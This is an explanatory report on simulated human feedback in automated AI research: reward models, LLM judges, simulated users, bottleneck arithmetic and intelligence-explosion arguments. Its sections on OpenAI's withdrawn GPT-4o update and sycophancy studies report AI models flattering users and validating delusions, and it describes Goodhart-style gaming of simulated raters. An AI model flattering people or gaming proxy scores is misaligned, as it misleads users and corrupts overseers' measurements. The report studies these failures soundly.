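# Simulating human feedback and behaviour in automated AI research

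## Where human responses enter AI research

Companies that build AI assistants improve them by experiment. In a cycle called the research loop, a researcher proposes a change to how the system learns, carries it out, measures the result and chooses what to try next. AI agents, which are language models that can run code and work through long tasks on their own, now do a growing share of this work.

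Some of the loop's measurements, called human signals, can only come from people. Researchers may want to know which of two answers people prefer, how they behave over a long conversation, or whether they are better off a month later. Simulating human feedback means using a model to predict what people would say or do, so the loop can continue without waiting for them.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company wants its chat assistant to get better at helping people who are stuck on school maths. A typical user asks why 6 divided by a half is 12, when dividing is supposed to make numbers smaller.

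The company starts with a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text from a large amount of writing. The base model has learned a lot about fractions, but it may well continue the user's message with three more homework questions instead of answering it. Further training, called post-training, turns it into a usable assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a failed ChatGPT update, describes the usual steps. The company first trains the model on good responses written by people or earlier models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

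In one turn of the loop, a researcher might suspect that the assistant recites rules too much, and propose adding several thousand explanations that begin with a picture (how many half-pizzas are there in six pizzas?). The team would then train a new version on them, compare it with the old one, and keep or drop the change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research in much the same way, into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

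People enter this cycle at three points, and Meta has published an unusually full record of all three. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company took the model behind its social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions, starting in January 2024. Those characters are meant for entertainment and company rather than for teaching fractions, but the same methods apply.

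Human responses first enter AI research as a source of reward for training. Meta's annotators read a conversation and rank alternative replies to it. Choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt is called a preference comparison. In the maths example, an annotator would read the pizza explanation next to one that says "flip the second fraction and multiply", and pick one. Meta used many such choices to train models that score replies, then used the scores to train the chat model.

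Before a release, people also compare whole versions of a model. Meta had annotators chat with the old and new models at once. At each turn, the annotator chose the better of the two replies, and the system continued the conversation from one of them at random so that the history would not favour either model. Before public launch, each new version beat its predecessor in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons.

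The third place is live use. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the new or current version and compares what the two groups do. Meta typically gave each group 10% of traffic and measured for a week. It tracked how often people engaged and how much they did when they engaged. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after launch improved on the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second.

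Live user behaviour can also feed into training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a user of Meta's assistant would put a heart emoji on a response. The signal is sparse, since only about 0.1% of messages get one. They used reactions from users because annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, while ordinary users have their own goals, and the two groups can want different things. When they trained an assistant partly on the predicted hearts and tested it on real users, hearts rose by as much as 28%. They warn that slower signals, such as whether people keep coming back, can be much harder to model.

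### What a program can score and what it cannot

A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute without a person. For example, if a user asks for 6 divided by a half, a few lines of code can check whether the reply says 12. A program can also score code by whether it passes its tests.

With a reward like this, the loop can run very quickly. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyses 1,338 runs in which agents post-trained models by themselves. The average run included nearly four rounds of training and about fourteen evaluations. In one run, the coding agent Claude Code trained four successive versions of a model on grade-school maths problems and raised the model's score from 0.10 to 0.65 within four hours, without anyone having to read an answer.

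Finding out whether the pizza explanation helped a confused reader requires a reader who was confused to begin with. That reader might say that it helped, prefer it to another explanation, work out 5 divided by a quarter unaided, or still be able to do so a week later. These measures can disagree, since a warm and fluent explanation may please someone without teaching them anything. A program could usefully check the explanation for false statements, but that wouldn't show whether it helped the reader.

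Once someone has written down that the answer is 12, that answer key works for every later version of the model. A person's judgement of an explanation, however, applies only to that explanation. The next version will write new explanations that nobody has read, so researchers need people to judge those too. Nie and colleagues rebuilt part of their training data from recent user conversations with every model update, to keep it close to what the current model was producing.

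Most products need to do well on both kinds of score, and doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the other. When OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called their intelligence extraordinary but conceded that the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the statement in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

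### Models that stand in for people

Researchers already use models in place of people at each of the three points. A simulated rater is a model that predicts how a person would judge an output, and there are two common ways to make one.

A reward model is a simulated rater trained on human preferences to give each response a numerical score. Given two new explanations of dividing by a half, it might score the pizza one at 1.8 and the rule at 0.4, which predicts that people would prefer the pizza one. The models that Meta trained on its annotators' choices are reward models. An LLM judge is an existing language model that a researcher instructs to grade or compare outputs, without needing to train it on preferences first, for example by asking which explanation a confused twelve-year-old would find clearer. Meta used LLM judges for narrower questions, such as whether a reply sounded preachy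 or broke the user's instructions.

A simulated user is a model that takes the person's part in the conversation, producing what that person would say or do next. In this example, it would ask about 6 divided by a half, read the reply, and perhaps write back that it still doesn't see why anything gets flipped. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) sets an ambitious goal of building an agent that can simulate every action a specific user may take when attempting a specific task with a specific system. Earlier simulators mostly predicted choices from a short list, such as whether someone would click on a search result. Language models made it practical to simulate open-ended conversation. This appeals to developers because it lets them generate training data and run repeatable tests without taking up real people's time.

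All of these are proxies, meaning measurements that a research loop optimises in place of the human response the researchers care about. Signals from real people are often proxies too, and optimising them can cause problems, as OpenAI's post-mortem of a ChatGPT update shows. In April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's early assessment was that the ratings had probably contributed to this behaviour.

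This is only one episode, but a simulator that perfectly reproduced those thumbs ratings and A/B results would have led to the same model being approved. So it matters which human responses a simulator predicts, as well as how accurately it predicts them.

### How much of the loop AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives the most detailed recent figures. In October, agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied a lot by type of work, with agents completing unaided 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may reflect changes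 in what researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

Anthropic uses a different measure and finds a broadly similar pattern. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* defines leading as completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous.

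*PostTrainBench* (2026) directly tests how well agents can do post-training. It gives an agent a base model, lets it find data, write code and choose a training method, then scores the result on held-out benchmarks. When the test came out in March, the best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official versions, which the models' makers had post-trained. By November the gap was narrower on at least one small model, for which *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for a general coding agent and 44.8% for the official version.

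That last pair of numbers averages over very different results. The agent beat the official version at calling software tools (93.5% against 84%), where a program can check the output, but did far worse on ArenaHard (13.6% against 49.2%), where an LLM judge compares answers to open-ended requests. The other results don't consistently show agents doing well on tasks a program can score and badly on the rest. A different agent reached 37.2% on ArenaHard, and two of the three general agents beat the official model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a model also grades. No person rated anything in ArenaHard or HealthBench, so these scores only show how well agents satisfy a simulated rater.

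The evidence on overall speed has a similar gap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. But METR acknowledges that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). How helpful people find the models could be improving faster or slower than that, and the index does not measure this.

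People have two roles in AI research, and the automation figures cover only one of them. As researchers, they choose ideas, plan experiments and judge results, and they still matter a great deal in this role. Infobae notes that the post-training researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with every idea they named for two recent models. Better agents may well take over more of this work. People are also the source of the human signal, and here a more capable agent doesn't help in the same way. It can only predict whether a confused reader will understand, and the prediction is right only if it matches the reader's actual response.

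The speed or quality of the human signal might therefore become a bottleneck. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), predicts more generally that the tasks which are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. If agents can propose a change, train on it and run the automated tests in an afternoon, but the A/B test still takes a week, then the A/B test limits how often the loop can repeat. The total delay depends on how many changes need such a test. Quality matters too, because inaccurate ratings can lead researchers to pick the wrong version, however quickly the ratings arrive.

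Simulated raters and users could remove the wait for human responses. The open questions are whether they predict real people well enough that a research loop guided by their answers produces an assistant real people would also have chosen, and how to check this without asking real people.

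## Working out whether human responses are the slowest step

Whether people slow down automated research depends on how long each cycle waits for them and on what the research is meant to improve. A team can make a useful first estimate with simple arithmetic.

### Estimating the limit

Suppose the company with the maths assistant takes ten days to complete one cycle. It spends seven days preparing data, training the new version and running automated tests, and three days waiting while people compare the new explanations with the old ones. If AI agents do those seven days of work ten times as fast, the work takes 0.7 days. The human evaluation still takes three days, so the whole cycle takes 3.7 days and is only 2.7 times as fast as before.

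This is an example of Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of the original time goes on work that becomes s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 0.7 and s is 10. However large s becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

| Speed-up of everything except human evaluation | Length of cycle | Overall speed-up | Share of cycle spent waiting for people |
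|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 1 | 30% |
| 2 times | 6.5 days | 1.54 | 46% |
| 10 times | 3.7 days | 2.70 | 81% |
| 100 times | 3.07 days | 3.26 | 98% |
| No limit | 3 days | 3.33 | 100% |

Waiting for human responses caused fairly little of the delay at first, and became the main cause only because everything else got faster. An estimate based on last year's timings can therefore be badly out of date.

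The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that every change goes to people. If the team sends only one change in ten to people, the average cycle includes 0.3 days of human evaluation. The tenfold speed-up then shortens the average cycle from 7.3 days to 1 day. The team can also try other ideas while it waits for human responses, which helps as long as those ideas don't depend on the result.

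To estimate p for a real loop, someone has to log when each step starts and finishes, how long it spends in queues, and which results the next decision had to wait for. A ten-day rating job doesn't slow the loop if nobody needs the results sooner.

### Volume, delay and cost

Three days of human evaluation might mean three days of steady rating, or a long wait to recruit people followed by an hour of rating. It helps to estimate the number of judgements, the delay and the cost separately, since a team can often reduce one without changing the others.

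The number of judgements a team needs depends mainly on how small a difference it wants to detect. If people make n comparisons between two versions of similar quality, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about 0.98/√n. With 1,500 judgements, the margin is 2.5 percentage points, which is only just small enough to detect the largest gain between pre-launch versions of Meta's chat model. A margin of half a point requires about 38,000 judgements. Real studies usually need more, because judgements from the same person or about the same prompt aren't independent.

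Raters can work in parallel, so collecting many judgements need not take long. If each judgement takes two minutes, 1,500 of them add up to 50 hours of work, which a hundred people could finish in half an hour.

Hiring more people doesn't help when the team needs to measure what happens over time. The team has to wait a week to find out whether a pupil can still divide by a fraction a week after reading the pizza explanation. Finding out whether users keep coming back, or are better off after months of using the assistant, takes even longer. If the company replaced its three-day evaluation with the one-week test, the original cycle would take 14 days, and even infinitely fast agents could only halve it. The team could run many such tests at once, but each result would still describe a model that was at least a week old.

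The cost of human feedback rises with the number of judgements and the expertise they require. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) calls live testing with people the gold standard for conversational AI, but prohibitively expensive. How much that expense matters depends on what the rest of the research loop costs, and one recent experiment gives enough detail to compare the two.

### Four days of research without human ratings

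Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, describe a system that lets AI agents do post-training research without human ratings. The researchers, from ByteDance and three American universities, gave each of four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a server with eight GPUs (the chips that train and run models). The agents' goal was to raise the test score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, as high as possible. They could use public datasets, problems they generated and samples from models they had trained. They could not use a stronger model as a teacher, and nobody gave them research advice.

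The test suite covered maths competitions, logic puzzles, coding, general knowledge, instruction following and multi-step tasks in a simulated household. Rules or programs graded every answer. Even the instruction-following test used only instructions a program can check, such as a word limit. Zhou and colleagues also kept back a second suite, which tested the same six abilities on different material. The agents didn't know it existed.

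In 104 hours, the agents raised the model's average score from 15.9 to 67.3. Alibaba's own instruct model, the version it had post-trained to follow instructions, scored 66.5. On the hidden suite, the agents' model rose from 9.2 to 48.2, against 47.9 for Alibaba's. Both leads are well within the margin of error, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference of −0.8 to +2.4 points on the first suite and −2.0 to +2.6 on the hidden suite. The two models are therefore best treated as performing equally well.

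They did so with a model that was far better at the household tasks and far worse at logic. Without the household tasks, Alibaba's instruct model would lead by 1.8 points on the first suite and 1.2 on the second. Alibaba's reasoning version of the same model, which works through problems at length before answering, scored much higher than both models, with 80.5 on the first suite and 63.0 on the second.

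The agents used known methods. They trained models on public worked solutions, applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, averaged the weights of their best models, and trained on the shortest correct answers those models gave.

One episode shows how fast scoring helped the agents. About ten hours in, an agent read through its model's graded answers and noticed that many got stuck in repetition. Most of the tests made the model always choose the most likely next word, which tended to trap it in loops. During reinforcement learning, the model chose words partly at random and rarely looped, so training didn't fix the problem. The agent changed the training so that the model always chose the most likely word in a quarter of the practice answers, and looping answers got no reward. With this change and a new set of practice problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. All four agents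 were using the new method within six hours of its first use.

The agents requested 255 full evaluations over the whole campaign. Each covered 3,826 questions and tasks and typically took 26 minutes. Evaluation used 22% of the available GPU time, which works out at roughly $10 per full evaluation. The campaign cost about $11,800, of which $1,074 paid for running the agents.

The agents spent about 9% of their time working and 87% waiting for jobs to finish. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast thinking would have made the campaign only about 1.1 times as fast. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, so computing power limited the campaign's speed. Zhou and colleagues also point to a lack of variety in the agents' ideas. All four agents chose the same main dataset within an hour, and after the best score reached 60 on the first day, it rose only about seven points over the other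 three days.

The human contribution came before the campaign began. People built the tests and the research environment and published the datasets, many of which contained the output of stronger models. The agents could then reuse all of this repeatedly without waiting for anyone.

### The same campaign with human ratings

Suppose the aim had been a model that people prefer talking to, and people had carried out all 255 evaluations. A reasonable round number is 1,500 judgements per evaluation, which is about as many as *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* used across all ten of its model pairs (1,507). The campaign would then have needed 255 × 1,500 = 382,500 judgements.

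At two minutes each, the ratings would take 12,750 hours. Finishing them in the same 104 hours would require about 123 people rating at all times. At an assumed $15 an hour, the ratings would cost about $191,000, or 16 times as much as the actual campaign. Each evaluation would cost $750 instead of about $10.

A company with a large budget could pay for that, but it would still face the delay. The agents' final model was the last in a chain of at least eight, each made from earlier ones by training or averaging. If human results on each model took a day to arrive and the agents waited for them before continuing, the waiting alone would take at least eight days, while the entire campaign took a little over four. With a one-week memory test at each step, the wait would be at least eight weeks.

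This is a deliberately extreme case. The 255 evaluations covered 174 different models, since the agents tested some more than once to average out noise. People wouldn't need to see most of these models. They might rate only the four that the agents submitted, which would take 6,000 judgements and cost about $3,000. Zhou and colleagues mention a competition called RSI Arena that ranks agents' models by human preference. But if people see only the finalists, all the earlier choices depend on automatic tests, which may rule out a model that people would have loved.

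### Why many researchers expect compute to be the limit

In March 2024, the research organisation Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that AI had fully automated their company's research. Each employee would have 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much thinking. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that most of the five said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

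Their estimates of the overall speed-up were very uncertain, ranging from 2 to 20 times. Under Amdahl's law, that would mean that between 5% and 50% of the process could not be sped up. One of the five stressed that real-world data arrives slowly in areas such as robotics, protein folding and fusion control. Human ratings raise a similar problem, because the measurement happens outside the computer.

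I would not put much weight on interviews with five people Forethought found through its own contacts, especially because the interviewers asked specifically about ways around the compute bottleneck.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers for the research organisation Epoch AI, mostly about which tasks AI would take over first. All eight expected coding and debugging to come first, well before choosing hypotheses or interpreting results. Compute came up as one of several possible obstacles. Their work fell into six areas, such as designing experiments and analysing results. Collecting human judgements was not a separate area, though it could count as part of running an experiment.

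More recent work with actual agents also suggests that compute is the bottleneck. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) addresses the problem that an agent can propose far more ideas than it has the compute to test. The "preferences" here are predictions of which experiments are worth running, not what users like. Agents using such a model achieved in about 15 hours what unaided agents achieved in 24. So agents can get more out of a fixed supply of compute by choosing their experiments better.

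Software improvements can also get more out of the same compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and the better systems then improve it faster still, on the same hardware. It argues that more efficient algorithms could reduce the two main obstacles to this loop, limited compute for experiments and training runs that last months. More efficient algorithms would not, however, shorten the week it takes to find out whether a pupil has forgotten something.

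In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list several things that could hold AI companies back: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time. Waiting for people could fall under several of these, but they consider training runs the most significant slow process. They find the evidence on compute mixed and have no direct evidence on slow processes. Because much of the necessary data exists only inside AI companies, Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report how much each of these things slows them down.

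### Whether a shortage of human data would stop an acceleration

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) argues that data limits would slow a software-driven acceleration without stopping it. Software progress means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments, so the acceleration doesn't depend on an ever-growing supply of data.

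It does depend on better data, which will become harder to get. Companies currently pay experts for demonstrations and build training tasks from software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to construct better examples itself. Today's models also learned current techniques from millions of human-written documents, but AI will have no human explanations of any new techniques it invents.

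Forethought expects these data problems to lengthen each step by a similar proportion. For example, if four successive generations of AI would otherwise take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a 50% slowdown would make them take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months. Each generation would still take half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the acceleration, but it says they might significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

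That argument is convincing if every step is slowed by the same factor, but waiting for people can add a fixed delay. If every generation needs a one-month trial with users, the same four steps take 13, 7, 4 and 2.5 months. Later steps can get close to one month but never below it, so the acceleration fades.

Forethought also mostly discusses training data, which a team can reuse, rather than ratings, which a team must collect again for each new model. So I think its conclusion holds for research whose results can be scored without people, but doesn't cover research where each step needs new responses from them.

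### Why others expect people to be the limit

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated research will be "bottlenecked on signal". The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at its tests but to improve much less at the real tasks. He cites SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept.

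Reed doubts that simulation can solve this. He argues that an AI can't judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand, and he speculates that some preferences don't exist until people face a real choice. The claim about preferences is much stronger than the evidence from SWE-bench, which shows that one automatic grader is unreliable but doesn't show that a simulator couldn't predict the maintainers' decisions.

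Reed and Forethought both think that AI could become very good at AI research inside a data centre, but they disagree about how easily it would then learn everything else. Forethought expects the research to produce an algorithm that learns from about as little experience as a person needs. It calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would supply 300 years of experience in a job. Reed thinks that AI can't develop such an algorithm without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

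Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, observe that reinforcement learning works well where a program can verify success, but consider it unclear how to extend it to tutoring or everyday help, where the model has to learn how people will respond. They suggest training with simulated users, though they think current ones have serious faults. They also note that an agent can already produce more research or code than its user can take in, so the person is a bottleneck in using AI as well as in training it.

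Balog and Zhai (2025) argue in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* that reliance on human interaction data is a critical bottleneck, because collecting it is slow, expensive and hard to scale. All three claims are plausible, but Balog and Zhai don't measure how much time collecting the data adds to a development cycle.

### Which goals need human responses

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that human responses hardly affect the pace of AI. The feedback loop depends on AI getting better at AI research, which mostly means better code, maths and experiments. Programs can score these, so the loop could run for a long time with very few human ratings. The resulting systems could work on assistants and tutoring later.

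I think this is largely right for code and maths. The *Athanor* campaign is direct evidence, though it involved one small model and a single run. Chan and colleagues make the same point about AI research in general, because agents can quickly test whether a change helped. There are exceptions, though. Code can pass its tests and still be too messy for anyone to want to maintain, and Forethought notes that there is much less data showing good research taste than there is code.

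The argument is much weaker when the goal is a change in a person. A general assistant succeeds if people get what they need from it, and a tutor succeeds if the pupil learns. Only people's responses can show whether that happened. Studies of persuasion have almost nothing else to measure. To find out whether a model can change people's views on vaccination, researchers have to ask people before and after they talk to it, and again later if they want to know whether the change lasted.

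Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, includes both kinds of problem. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked on failures that could already be scored, where agents can make quick progress. It is much harder to score whether an assistant's flattery leads someone into a bad decision, or whether a human supervisor understands an agent's report well enough to notice a mistake.

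The sceptic's last point, that better AI could deal with these problems later, is partly right. A model that learned what people like from a thousand ratings instead of a million would greatly reduce the cost of collecting them. But a one-month trial would still take a month unless the model could predict the result, and the team could trust that prediction only after comparing earlier ones with what real people did.

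## Deciding what the simulation has to reproduce, and how closely

Before comparing a simulator's predictions with what real people did, a team has to decide which human response the simulator should predict. It also needs to know how accurate the predictions must be for the decision they will inform, and how accurate they could be, given that people disagree with each other and change their minds.

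### Writing down the target

The target has a compact form:

P(response | person, context, stimulus)

This is the probability of each possible response, given who the person is, their situation and what the system has just shown them. In the maths example, the stimulus is the pizza explanation. The person might be a twelve-year-old who can multiply fractions but has never divided by a fraction. The context includes the earlier messages and the homework due tomorrow. The response could be a choice between two explanations, a follow-up question, or an attempt to divide 5 by a quarter.

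The target is a set of probabilities because similar pupils respond differently, and so does the same pupil on different days. Suppose 60% of such pupils would say they understand, 30% would ask why anything gets flipped, and 10% would give up. A simulator that always produces the most likely response would produce "I understand" every time, so it would never test an assistant on a pupil who gives up. Balog and Zhai list variation, including occasional outliers, among the properties a user simulator should have.

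In a conversation, each response becomes part of the context for the next, so an unrealistic early message from a simulated user can lead to situations that rarely arise in real conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as the "transition function" of the assistant's training environment, the rule that determines which situation follows each reply. The paper's simulated user also has a goal that the assistant can't see, because real users seldom say everything they want at the start.

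### Choosing which response to predict

One choice is whether to simulate the average person or a particular one. In a follow-up essay, *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, Lin and Tomlin point out that two people who say they know how a piece of linear algebra works may understand it very differently. A model trained on many such people may behave like the average one. That could be enough for choosing a default assistant for everyone, but a tutor that must adapt to each pupil needs to practise on pupils with different misunderstandings.

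A team also has to choose whether to reproduce what people say or what they do. Lin and Tomlin suggest modelling a person's behaviour separately from their underlying preferences, since people don't always act on what they want and may not yet know what they want. For example, someone booking a hotel may not remember that they like having a gym until they see one advertised.

If 55% of pupils prefer the pizza explanation and 45% prefer the rule, a team deciding whether to offer both needs to know how divided the pupils are. A simulator that answers only "pizza" gets the majority preference right but leaves out the split. LLM judges don't reliably predict this kind of disagreement. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a judge's possible verdicts with the spread of human ratings of the same answers. The two were weakly correlated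 for helpfulness and correctness, and uncorrelated for complexity and verbosity.

Some of the variation in human ratings isn't worth reproducing. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that people often give a rating even when they have no opinion. Annotators may also interpret the question differently, since "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Personalisation may help if people want different things, but if they have read the question differently, the team should rewrite it before simulating the answers.

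### When real feedback is the wrong target

The choice between immediate reactions and later outcomes can matter more than all of these, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows. The update was sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the A/B tests before launch tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. No pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The expert testers didn't explicitly flag it either, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

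Testing the changes one at a time also hid the problem. The update combined new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But a longer-term measure would not necessarily have helped, because return visits, which take longer to measure than a thumbs-up, favoured the same model. A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reported that the version had won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The investigation also reported, in contrast to OpenAI's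 account, that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was too sycophantic.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Across this and two related experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the model again. But after the live chat, those who had talked to the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These are intentions stated straight after one conversation, and Cheng and colleagues didn't follow up on whether the relationships recovered.

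A simulator of the ratings in this experiment would score the sycophantic model higher, while a simulator of willingness to apologise would score the other model higher. Which simulator to use depends on what the assistant is for.

A team can also measure the unwanted behaviour directly. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B results look good. Anthropic has since looked for sycophancy in real use, and reported in 2026 that Claude behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted by Simon Willison).

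### How accurate the simulator has to be

If a team only wants to choose between finished systems, the simulator has to rank them as real people would. This property is called ranking validity, and a fairly crude simulator can have it. For example, an LLM judge that scores every explanation two points too high will still pick the best one. Balog and Zhai find it encouraging that in search engine evaluation, researchers' records of which pages are relevant are always incomplete, but the gaps seldom change which engine scores best.

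Errors don't cancel out this way when they depend on what is being tested. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one reply drew on stored information about them. With ordinary instructions to the model, people preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. LLM judges and reward models chose the reply with memory substantially more often than the users did. A team relying on such a judge could easily conclude that memory helps, and testing more prompts would make the team more confident in that conclusion.

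The simulation also needs to be more accurate when the models being compared are nearly tied. Meta's pre-launch models beat their predecessors so narrowly that a three-point bias towards the older model's style could have reversed any of those results.

When an improvement costs money, the simulator also needs to get its size right. Suppose real people prefer a new version 52% of the time and the simulator predicts 65%. The simulator has picked the right version, but if that version costs twice as much to run, the team may pay for an improvement that few people notice. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real customers on retail support tasks and found errors of this kind. The simulated customers made AI agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Changing which model played the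 customer moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

Training against a simulator is the most demanding use, because the assistant changes in response to it. The simulator has to be right about replies that nobody had written when the team tested it. A simulated pupil that says "I understand" whenever an explanation contains a picture might rank today's explanations correctly, if the ones with pictures happen to be better. But training against it would reward the assistant for adding pictures to everything, including pictures that make no sense. A simulator used for training therefore has to rank a much wider range of replies correctly, though the exact size of each effect may matter less unless the team is weighing clarity against other goals.

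Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, with the same judges and training method. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. The assistant trained with it earned higher rewards in simulation, but real people preferred it to the original only 50.6% of the time (margin of error 4.2 points). Another simulated user had learned from real users' messages, and people preferred the assistant trained with that one to the original 58.1% of the time (margin of error 3.8 points).

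A sim-to-real gap is a difference between results with simulated people and results with real ones. It matters more for some tasks than others. On a separate automated test, the assistant trained with the learned simulator did much better at creative writing than the one trained with the role-player, but the two did not differ significantly at maths or coding. Maths and coding tasks usually have a correct answer, so the user's behaviour matters less.

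### What an assistant fails to learn from an unrealistic user

Lin and Tomlin's first essay, *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, describes five faults in language models that play users. Each fault leaves a corresponding gap in an assistant trained against these models.

| Fault | Example | What the assistant fails to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Too knowledgeable | A "beginner" in linear algebra understands any explanation and corrects the teacher | How to teach someone something new |
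| Perfect memory | A simulated programmer can take in a 10,000-line code change at once | How to present work in pieces a person can follow and check |
| Too compliant | A simulated patient volunteers every relevant symptom | How to draw out what people forget or leave unsaid |
| Unstable beliefs | A model contradicts itself, or changes its answer for reasons that wouldn't move a person | How to explain or persuade with good reasons |
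| Goals only acted out | A simulated shopper accepts the first reasonable coffee machine | How to find out what someone really wants |

A simulated pupil could easily know in advance why 6 divided by a half is 12, remember every step, answer whatever the tutor asks, have no lasting belief that division makes numbers smaller, and not care whether it passes Friday's test. Almost any explanation would satisfy it, so the tutor would have no reason to find a better one.

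The essay argues mostly from examples, but later studies support parts of it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were wordy and uniformly polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 15.3% of real customers' messages. The paper says such customers put agents in "easy mode". It also proposes a summary score called the User-Sim Index. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that simulators struggled to pursue a goal consistently over a long conversation.

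Better models won't necessarily fix all these problems. Lin and Tomlin expect some, such as losing track of a long conversation, to fade as models improve. But a more capable model probably has even more knowledge that a beginner lacks. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that better assistants made worse simulated users, because their developers had trained them to write complete, well-organised messages, and people often don't write that way. Instructions such as "be persistent" don't help much either. They can make a simulated shopper reject three coffee machines, but the rejections still don't reflect a concern such as having to clean the machine every week.

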